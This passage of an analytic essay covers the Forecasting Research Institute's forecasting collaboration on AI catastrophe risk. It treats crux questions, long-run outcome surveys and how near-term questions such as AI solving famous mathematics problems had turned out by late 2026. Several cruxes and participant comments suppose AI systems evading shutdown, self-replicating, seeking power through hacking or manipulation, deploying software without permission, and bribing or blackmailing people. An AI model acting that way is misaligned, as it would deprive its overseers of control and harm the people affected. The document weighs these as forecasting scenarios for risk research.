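The pair usually disagree about P(C) as well, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds. Blake, a skeptic, gave the ARC Evals crux a 15% chance, or odds of 0.176. Yael, a concerned participant, gave it 31.5%, or odds of 0.460. The square root of the product is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%.

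Ranked by how much of their disagreement the crux would remove, Blake and Yael were the middle pair of the 121 possible pairs between the groups. Their forecasts of catastrophe work out as follows:

| ARC Evals outcome | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| "Yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| "No" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
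| Average, with "yes" at 22.17% | – | – | 21.66 | 0.466 |

D falls from 0.493 to 0.466, so the VOD is about 0.026. The best possible crux would remove the whole 0.493, and 0.026 is 5.35% of that, which gives the figure of about 5%.

The 5.35% is a share of KL divergence, not of the gap in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by 5.35% to get an expected disagreement of 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps themselves gives about 21.66, so the expected narrowing is only about 1.0 point rather than 1.2.

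Yael's and Blake's forecasts converge only if evaluators don't find that AI has these abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. If evaluators announce that AI does have them, Yael's forecast rises by 7.6 percentage points and Blake's by 0.02, so the gap grows. The same is largely true of the two groups. Without such a finding by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 22.78%, having seen years of progress without these dangers appearing. A positive finding might multiply many skeptics' estimates several times and still leave them around 1%, so the evidence that would best vindicate the concerned group could widen the gap in percentage points.

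Yael has no reason to expect this convergence. A consistent forecast already allows for both answers, so with Yael's own 31.5% chance of a "yes," the average gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9, and FRI's compromise probability is between the two. For this pair, the predicted convergence arises because Blake considers the alarming result less likely than Yael does, which gives the "no" that would reassure Yael more weight than Yael would give it.

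A pair that disagrees more strongly about the crux should therefore show a larger effect. Flint, a skeptic, gave the crux a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%. Resolving it would remove about 23% of their disagreement on average. This figure is mainly useful as a measure of how differently they expect the next few years to go. How much they actually converge depends on which of them the outcome surprises.

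ARC Evals was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The next question, about an AI writing and deploying better AI software without permission, was the most convergent for only seven. The median pair's raw VOD was second highest for a 100-fold fall within one month in the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major area of AI. Both groups thought such a fall would be a sign that AI was improving itself.

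### Events that would push them apart

For typical pairs, the crux expected to widen disagreement most was whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. The middle pair on this question was Riley, who put catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, who put it at one in a billion. Riley gave a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower Riley's forecast to 15%, while a "no" would raise it to about 33.8%. Claire gave a "yes" a 1% chance and wouldn't revise the one-in-a-billion forecast either way. Their compromise probability for a "yes" is a little under 5%, so the "no" that would raise Riley's forecast gets nearly all the weight. The VOD is −10.33% of the maximum, which means they should expect to disagree about a tenth more than they do now.

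Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts whatever the researchers said. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so he wouldn't follow them just because they had changed their minds; it would depend on their reasons.

Another flash question, with a similar result, asked whether the US government would adopt at least four of 12 ideas for AI regulation published by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Every concerned participant who answered would find this reassuring, and they gave it a median probability of 65%, but the skeptics' median was only 15%. The compromise again gives extra weight to the disappointing outcome, and the median VOD was −7.10%. A question can therefore count as divergent because skeptics are more pessimistic than concerned participants about something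 that would make the world safer.

Of all 37 questions, the most informative for the concerned group was whether there would be explosive growth, defined as the world economy exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. The question scored 8.93% of the maximum VOI, but it doesn't resolve until 2070. The two groups' forecasts didn't overlap. Skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, and concerned participants' from 15% to 75%. People within each group also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change.

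Vincent, a concerned participant, would put the probability of catastrophe at 60% after such growth and 13.9% without it, because economically useful AI and extremely dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella, in the same group, would put it at 1% after the growth and 19.8% without it. Stella had noticed that the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that met the definition would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Two people on the same side could therefore see the same growth and draw opposite conclusions, partly because of a clause in the resolution criteria. They would not discover this difference by arguing only about whether AI will cause such growth.

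### How reliable are these forecasts?

Nobody knows whether people are good at this kind of forecasting. Someone who says "28% if C happens" may never find out whether the number was sensible, because C may not happen, and even if it does, the catastrophe question stays open until 2100. Most evidence that skilled forecasters can predict world events covers horizons of two years or less.

The answers also changed with more thought. The concerned group's median forecast if the escalating warning shots happened was 37% on the ten-minute version of the question and 17% on the hour-long version. The disasters had looked like one of the group's clearest reasons for alarm, but on the longer version they made the median participant less worried. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Most of the ranked cruxes had only a ten-minute version, and as few as five concerned participants answered some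 of them.

Other answers were logically impossible. For example, someone might give catastrophe a 1% chance overall, a crux a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if the crux occurs. The last two numbers imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which contradicts the first. FRI asked people to fix such answers and dropped the six sets that remained inconsistent. It dropped another seven that implied catastrophe would be certain or impossible if the crux did not occur. These thirteen were a small share of the 647 sets, but four of them concerned whether superforecasters would change their minds, which was the skeptics' top-ranked crux and had few answers to begin with.

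To test how much the rankings depended on who took part, FRI ran a bootstrap test. It repeatedly drew groups of 11 from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the rankings each time. The concerned group's top questions were stable across samples. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order lower down their list was mostly noise, so the difference between sixth and twelfth place means little. The question about US regulation, for instance, beat the next question only about half the time.

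Participants may also misjudge their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely change their forecasts, yet three people in the concerned group lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI. Reactions can also be hard to interpret, because a law might reduce the risk directly, but its passage might also mean that something frightening had happened first. Most participants seem to have considered what an event would imply about other developments, so we can't infer from their forecasts whether they thought the event itself would help or harm.

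A skeptic and a concerned participant could also imagine different events when they read the same question. If it asks them to assume that an AI will resist shutdown, one may picture a technicality in a laboratory test and the other a system holding off a government. They would then give different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to any particular event. Tighter definitions would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

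### Could better questions do more?

FRI's project had no earlier results to compare its cruxes with, but McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) supplied a partial comparison in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, about events that would significantly change their estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions alongside the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms.

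Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.025). The best interview question was whether AI systems would take some drastic action against a country's residents, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum VOI, while no popular question scored above 0.28%. Careful interviews can therefore find much better questions than selecting by popularity, though popular questions are easy to beat because forecasting platforms don't set out to find cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues averaged scores across people, so one person's high score can raise a result, and their percentages aren't directly comparable with the medians from the 2023 project.

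Probability theory limits how far even a very good question can be expected to move the skeptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. People this confident must expect most answers to leave their estimates roughly unchanged. Several surprises together might move them much further than any one would, but FRI asked about each crux separately. It therefore has no forecasts of what participants would think if all of these things happened: evaluators found dangerous capabilities, AI was rewriting its own software, and the superforecasters became worried too.

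## What did the skeptics and the concerned forecasters turn out to share?

FRI's main question covered one kind of disaster by 2100, and the two groups' answers differed 170-fold. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed everyone about a wider range of outcomes, some as late as the year 3023, and the answers were much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one severe bad outcome by then. The groups agreed less than these figures suggest, because they had different disasters and different centuries in mind.

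### Powerful AI by 2100, but in charge by when?

The typical skeptic and the typical concerned participant both expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as having arrived if FRI asked a panel of US economists and more than 60% of them agreed that it had.

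The survey had no question about when powerful AI would arrive, so one respondent might have had 2035 in mind and another 2095. The skeptics also expected powerful AI to have much smaller effects. Their median probability for explosive economic growth by 2070 was 2%, compared with 43% in the concerned group.

The difference is clearest in the answers to another question, about when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future." To count, AI would have to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never," which suggests they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen.

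To find out why skeptics expected such a long delay, FRI's researchers read their written reasoning and interviewed three of them in follow-up calls. Some thought the remaining 5% of tasks would matter a great deal. They compared this to self-driving cars, where a long tail of difficult cases has kept people involved. Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find some difficult reasoning easier than physical tasks a small child can do. An AI that could outthink people would still need physical abilities to gain control of resources, and the skeptics expected robots to take longer. Two of the three interviewed also doubted in 2023 that AI would gain much more from reading text, but said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory data as humans do.

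Adoption could also be slow. Blake, a skeptic, argued that people often underestimate how attached others are to old technology. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because they had agreed to hold back. The concerned group's median was 4%.

Concerned participants answered several of these points. Quentin thought an AI could act in the physical world through people, by bribing or blackmailing them if necessary, and could do a lot of damage through computer systems alone. Xander expected human-level AI to be cheap to run and so easy to use for AI research, which would speed up later progress. If he is right, the last few percent of tasks might not hold AI back for long. The skeptics' date holds only if several obstacles last for centuries after AI has overtaken people at most cognitive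 work, or if people keep choosing not to hand over control.

The displacement question was also ambiguous, and some participants didn't regard displacement as necessarily bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), asked whether displacement would include people following the advice of AIs that really represented their interests, or people gradually enhancing themselves until they became AIs. Different readings of the question may explain part of the 405-year gap, though probably not all of it.

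### The same total, centuries apart

Six outcomes counted as severely bad. In three, humanity went extinct because people used AI to kill everyone, AI killed everyone intentionally, or AI did so by accident or as a side effect. In the fourth, the human population fell below half its 2023 level. In the last two, well-being fell below 4 out of 10, either mainly because people misused AI or mainly because AI lowered it without anyone directing it to. FRI measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their own lives, a rating that was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

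The groups spread the risk over time very differently:

| At least one of the six outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' medians for the three periods sum to 39.6%, yet their median of 70% for "none" leaves only 30%. Medians need not add up, so this isn't an error. For example, three forecasters might each give a 30% chance of disaster overall, with each considering a different period safe and splitting the 30% equally between the other two. The median for every period would then be 15%, and the three medians would sum to 45% rather than 30%. For the skeptics, 30% is the better estimate of a typical forecaster's total because it comes from a question about the whole thousand years.

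Even on that question, the groups were slightly further apart than 30% and 40% suggest. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants who answered gave "none" a lower probability than the median skeptic did.

How much the survey narrowed the disagreement depends on how one measures it. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned forecasters' final estimate was about 170 times the skeptics', a gap of about 20 percentage points. Counting all six outcomes by 2100 reduces the ratio to less than 5 but widens the gap to 27 points. Extending the deadline for all six to 3023 narrows the gap to 10 points. The agreement in percentage points therefore comes entirely from the later centuries, for which the skeptics add more risk than the concerned forecasters do.

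Both groups expected the most dangerous time to come fairly early, though the skeptics placed it later than the concerned group did. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as spreading their probability more evenly over the thousand years, which is true compared with the concerned group. But the last period is more than 800 years long, and the skeptics' medians come to about 10% per century before 2100, 12% in the century after that, and only 2.4% per century from 2200 on.

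If humanity reaches 2100 without any of the six outcomes, the skeptics are more worried than the concerned group about what follows. Their figures imply about a 24% chance of a bad outcome in the next nine centuries, compared with about 8% for the concerned group, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough answer. The skeptics expected the hardest part still to be ahead, while many concerned participants presumably expected the matter to be settled by then, because people would have learned to control very powerful AI after decades of living with it.

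### Which disasters did they expect?

For the years up to 2100, the survey also asked about each outcome separately:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
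| Well-being below 4, mainly from misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly from AI without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being 4–8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |

The largest disagreement was about AI killing everyone intentionally, which the median concerned participant thought about 800 times as likely as the median skeptic did, before rounding. Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that other skeptics would find this high. But he doubted that such an AI was inevitable by 2100, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.5%. Dean, another skeptic, thought that deceiving people would use up an AI's resources and make it perform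 worse than an honest one. Stella, from the concerned group, responded to the skeptics' hope that engineers would build AI with limited goals. She expected someone eventually to give a very intelligent system an unlimited goal, and thought that an AI that was safe only because of its limits would be unable to stop that system.

The disagreement was reversed for misuse that leaves people alive but miserable, for which the survey's example was a global surveillance state. The median skeptic gave this a 4% chance and the median concerned participant 2%, and at least three-quarters of the concerned group were below the skeptics' median. The probability that the concerned group assigned to extinction explains little of the gap. Their three extinction medians sum to 15.5%, and setting those cases aside would raise their 2% to only about 2.4%. The skeptics seem to have been more worried about this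 outcome, though the difference is small and comes from about 20 people.

The concerned group also thought very good outcomes were much more likely than the skeptics did. Its median probability for a world with powerful AI and well-being above 8 was 38%, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics. The skeptics generally expected AI to matter less this century and gave more weight to middling results, such as AI that remains a tool and changes the world about as much as the internet did. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which fits none of the survey's categories well.

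The two groups' forecasts of a bad outcome before 2100 therefore describe quite different things. If we add each group's medians for the six outcomes, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the total for the concerned group and less than 1% for the skeptics. Adding medians is imprecise, as the thousand-year figures show, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

For the later periods, FRI asked only about the six outcomes together, so nobody knows how much of the skeptics' 30% is extinction and how much is misery or a population crash. Low well-being or a smaller population also did not have to last to count, so humanity might recover from some of these disasters. Popular accounts can easily blur the difference between these outcomes and extinction. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists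 the skeptics' 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" alongside extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament. A reader could conclude that skeptics consider something close to extinction 30% likely.

Greenblatt, by contrast, thought the project's focus on extinction might be misleading. His probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with his views would rank a future in which people survive but permanently lose control among the greatest dangers. The six outcomes would include such a future only if many people died or were very unhappy.

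### Does a thousand-year agreement matter now?

The concerned group placed most of its risk before 2100, and the skeptics placed most of theirs afterward. This difference in timing matters more for present decisions than the similar totals, because people who agree that AI will probably cause a disaster at some point can still disagree about what to do this decade. Someone who expects the danger around 2300 can reasonably leave much of the work to people who will know far more about AI, but someone who expects it before 2050 may have no later generation to leave it to.

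The agreement still has some practical use. A person worried about the 22nd century has reason to avoid choices now that are hard to reverse, such as building a surveillance system that no later government can dismantle or letting institutions become dependent on AI they can't inspect. But the skeptics' nearer-term worries call for different remedies. Research on making AI follow its operators' intentions would do little to stop a government that wants to use AI for repression, and might help it.

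Many skeptics thought that even the low risks they forecast justified concern. Gus, who forecast a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, called 1% a high risk. Blake gave a 1.5% chance of AI killing at least 60% of humanity within five years, and called it "low but still exceptionally worrisome." Another skeptic described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes."

A person can consistently think the risk is small and still want governments to act on it. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and that such a catastrophe would kill nearly all of about 8 billion people. The measure would save about a million lives on average using the median skeptic's estimate of 0.12%, and 160 million using the concerned group's 20%. Saving a million lives would justify a very expensive program.

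But the same arithmetic counts against the skeptic who thought that policy should be the same for a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. If a long halt to AI development led to 10 million deaths by delaying medical advances, it would be clearly worthwhile under the concerned group's forecast and a mistake under the skeptics'. The skeptic's position works best for measures that require little sacrifice, which are worth taking at either probability. It could also hold for someone who gives great weight to future generations, since even a 0.12% chance of such an enormous loss may outweigh any harm to people alive today. Most governments don't reason this way, so how much they should give up depends largely on the size of the risk.

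The exact numbers may not be reliable. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a co-author of both FRI studies, describes a survey of several hundred members of the public whose median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. After the researchers showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. The lower estimate isn't necessarily better, because when FRI removed the rarest examples in a later test, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, so it is unclear whether their small probabilities are any more stable.

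Forecasts for the year 3023 must be even less reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions 25 years ahead, but were much less accurate than they were over two years. No one has tested forecasts over centuries. The closeness of the 30% and 40% forecasts may therefore partly reflect how little either group could say about such a distant future.

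Karger suggests that the two sides might do better to look for policies they both support than to keep arguing about the size of the risk. For example, he thinks they would readily agree that AI systems should be subject to some kind of liability regime. That is plausible, because making developers pay for harm they cause could be worthwhile at either group's level of risk. But Karger was guessing at their answer, since FRI's long-term survey had questions about what would happen and none about what anyone should do about it or how much they would be willing to pay.

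## How have the forecasters' near-term questions turned out so far?

Some of the short-range questions from FRI's 2023 collaboration already have answers, though nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100 or 3023. FRI planned to settle most of its 37 cruxes in 2030, some by asking a panel of experts. Until then, anyone can compare a question's wording with events, but a panel might later rule differently.

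### Famous problems in mathematics

One of the ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of several famous open problems. These included the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about a simple rule for turning one whole number into another, the unsolved problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%.

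The event the forecasters were asked about happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Two more results followed on November 20. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a stronger Navier–Stokes solution by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Unlike OpenAI's proof, theirs did not rely on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that is on both Hilbert's and the Clay Institute's problem lists.

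The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians had confirmed that every step was valid, using several proof-checking programs. The proof is harder to understand than to check. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages.

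FRI counts an AI system as "responsible" if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This seems to be enough, since the rule doesn't require the AI to work alone. The question looks like a "yes," more than three years early.

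The Clay Institute will take longer to decide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says the institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a qualifying publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. The 2023 crux doesn't mention the institute's approval, but FRI put a similar question to a newer panel in 2025 that Mayland reads as depending on it. The panel's experts gave a median chance of 20.4% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 20.5%. Mayland, who gave 40%, thought the institute's requirements might have lowered the others' forecasts. The same proof can therefore count as a "yes" on the 2023 question while the 2025 question is still pending, and a low forecast on the 2025 question need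 not reflect doubt about AI.

### What a "yes" was supposed to mean for risk

Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." The participants in FRI's project had more or less answered this in 2023. The median concerned participant would put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% if AI solved one of the listed problems and 23.75% if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The value of information from learning whether AI had solved one was 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic.

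Two groups of well-informed people expected that an AI's proof about prime numbers, one of the most impressive things an AI could do this decade, would barely change their disagreement. They mainly disagreed about what a powerful AI would want, whether it could kill everyone and how society would respond, and such a proof has little bearing on any of these.

Oddly, the concerned group's figure is lower after a "yes." Some participants may have thought that an AI this good at proofs would also help with alignment research. The order could also be an accident, because the median forecast in each list can come from a different person. The difference is small for a group whose forecasts varied so widely.

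Events were also more extreme than the question described. Participants had to imagine AI solving at least one Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and AI solved two within three months in 2026. Someone who had pictured a single success in 2029 might react more strongly to that, so the 2023 answers are a weak guide to how much participants have changed their minds since.

The skeptics made the better forecast here, since they gave twice the probability that the concerned group did to an event that happened. They could doubt that AI would cause a catastrophe without doubting that it would be good at mathematics.

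### Where the other cruxes stand

The table gives each group's median forecast on eight more questions, all for 2030 or shortly before. The last column is based on a reading of each question's wording, not on an official resolution.

| Crux | Skeptics | Concerned | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | Close to "yes"; depends on the meaning of "reliably" |
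| AI forecasts 100 questions better than the median of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | Contest due in 2030 |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, get resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | Open; a finding must cover all three |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a $10 million AI that sought power | 5% | 30% | Open; restricting a model is not enough |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | Open; a June 2026 order limited access instead |
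| At least 15% of Americans name AI as the most important problem | 5% | 5% | Gallup poll due on January 1, 2030 |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage in three days | 3% | 17% | Open |
| The 2022 tournament's superforecasters put AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | Survey due in 2030 |

The Riemann proof is 1,700 times as long as the coding question requires. But Lean code is a special case, because a program can verify it completely, whereas ordinary software can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. METR, formerly ARC Evals, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI's success rate falls below 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,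 which reached three hours and six minutes. An 80% success rate isn't what most people mean by reliable, but progress this fast makes a "yes" before 2030 very likely. A "yes" would also have mattered more to the concerned group than the mathematics did. Their median risk forecast was 25% if AI could write such code and 16% if it couldn't.

The question about a testing requirement produced the widest gap between the two groups of any of the 37 questions, 70 percentage points, yet neither group's median risk forecast depended on the answer. The closest event to such a requirement that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has ruled on came in June 2026. FRI had just asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the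 survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count because the models had already been released. The suspension wasn't a testing requirement either, though someone reading the headlines could easily have mistaken it for the kind of government action that the concerned group had predicted.

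The skeptics' forecasts about regulation varied widely. With ten minutes to think, they gave a median of 15% for the US adopting at least four of Muehlhauser's 12 policy ideas. On an hour-long version that required five, their median was 50%. The second version may have allowed an extra year, but that does little to explain why they rated a harder condition three times as likely. Neither median deserves much weight when the question resolves.

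The shutdown question requires only one instance of power-seeking, and a broad range of behavior qualifies, including hacking, taking control of a bank account and trying to manipulate people into acting for the AI. But the developers must then try to disable or destroy the system, which is a harder condition to meet. A company that instead paused the model, added safeguards or trained a replacement could argue that it had not tried to do either.

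The evaluators' question resolves "yes" only if evaluators find that a model can copy itself and evade deactivation. Some members of FRI's panel took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, but a developer's caution is not such a finding, and a model can be dangerous without those abilities. For the cyberattack question to resolve "yes", AI must be behind at least half of the ten most expensive attacks, and a breach must have killed or injured at least 100 people. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion, but that increase doesn't show that either condition has been met.

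In mid-2026, FRI's panel was still forecasting whether AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, a much less deadly event than the one in the damage question. The median superforecaster gave the less deadly event a 70% chance by 2050, and the median expert gave it 62%.

### Why it is too early to declare a winner

Seven of the 37 cruxes depend on a measurement in or around 2030, such as a poll or the technology sector's share of the stock market, and the question about explosive growth runs until 2070. Most of the others can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Scoring the forecasts now would therefore count events that have happened and leave out most of those that haven't.

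Early "yes" resolutions favor the group that expected more to happen, which was the concerned group. Its median was higher on 30 of the 37 questions, the skeptics' was higher on four, and three were tied. If the rest of the decade is uneventful, the skeptics will look much more accurate in 2030, when the deadlines pass without the events having happened. The mathematics question is one of the four on which the skeptics were higher, so its early "yes" helped them.

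### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts scored

FRI has formally scored 38 of the earlier tournament's questions. Superforecasters and experts came out almost level overall, but not on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
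| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the superforecasters had expected AI to win gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

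The experts gave each of these four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results favor the experts by perhaps three or four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. All four came from the same rapid improvement in AI, so a forecaster who missed one would probably miss the rest.

The superforecasters expected slow change, which hurt their forecasts on AI but helped them make up for those errors on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups expected too much progress, so they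 again erred in the same direction, but this time the superforecasters were closer.

Neither group has an impressive record. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

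### Have the superforecasters become more worried?

The skeptics' top crux would resolve "yes" only if the 2022 tournament's superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction from 0.38% to 5% by 2030, about a thirteenfold increase.

The closest thing to early results comes from the panel that answered the Millennium Prize question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters come from the same forecasting community as those in the tournament, but may not be the same people.

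These superforecasters now expect considerably more from AI than they did. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them halved in nine months, apparently without anyone organizing a debate. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, their median date for it is 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

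Someone can move from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" because they expect better medicine and faster growth, without fearing AI more. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

In May and June 2026, FRI's panel did forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. FRI's published summary doesn't give the superforecasters' medians for this question. Even if they now agreed with the experts' 10%, the crux would probably not resolve as a "yes." In 2022 the superforecasters gave extinction between a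 fifth and a sixth of the probability they gave catastrophe, and the same ratio would now put extinction at about 1.8%.

The experts' figures look lower than the 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's figure came from about 30 volunteers, while the newer panel is much larger and includes economists and policy specialists. The tournament also didn't ask people to assume a particular speed of AI progress. To learn whether views have changed, FRI would have to ask the same people the same question again, as the crux requires.

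### Should accuracy now count for 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the short-run accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. So far, then, the tournament's short-run results give no reason to trust one group's forecasts about AI at the end of the century over another's.

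That result is weaker than it sounds, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. The others covered topics ranging from bioweapons to carbon capture. Someone could forecast AI progress very well and still have an ordinary overall record because they did badly on hydrogen prices. Accuracy about AI could therefore be linked to beliefs about AI risk without the link showing up in these data.

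The scores bear fairly directly on one part of the risk forecasts, the timing of dangerous AI. Many skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and a forecaster whose olympiad prediction was ten years too late has reason to wonder whether that view is wrong in the same way. But timing explains only part of the disagreement. Even when the 2022 superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070, their median forecast for extinction was only 1%. A skeptic could admit being wrong on every capability question in this period and still think the concerned group's 20% was far too high.

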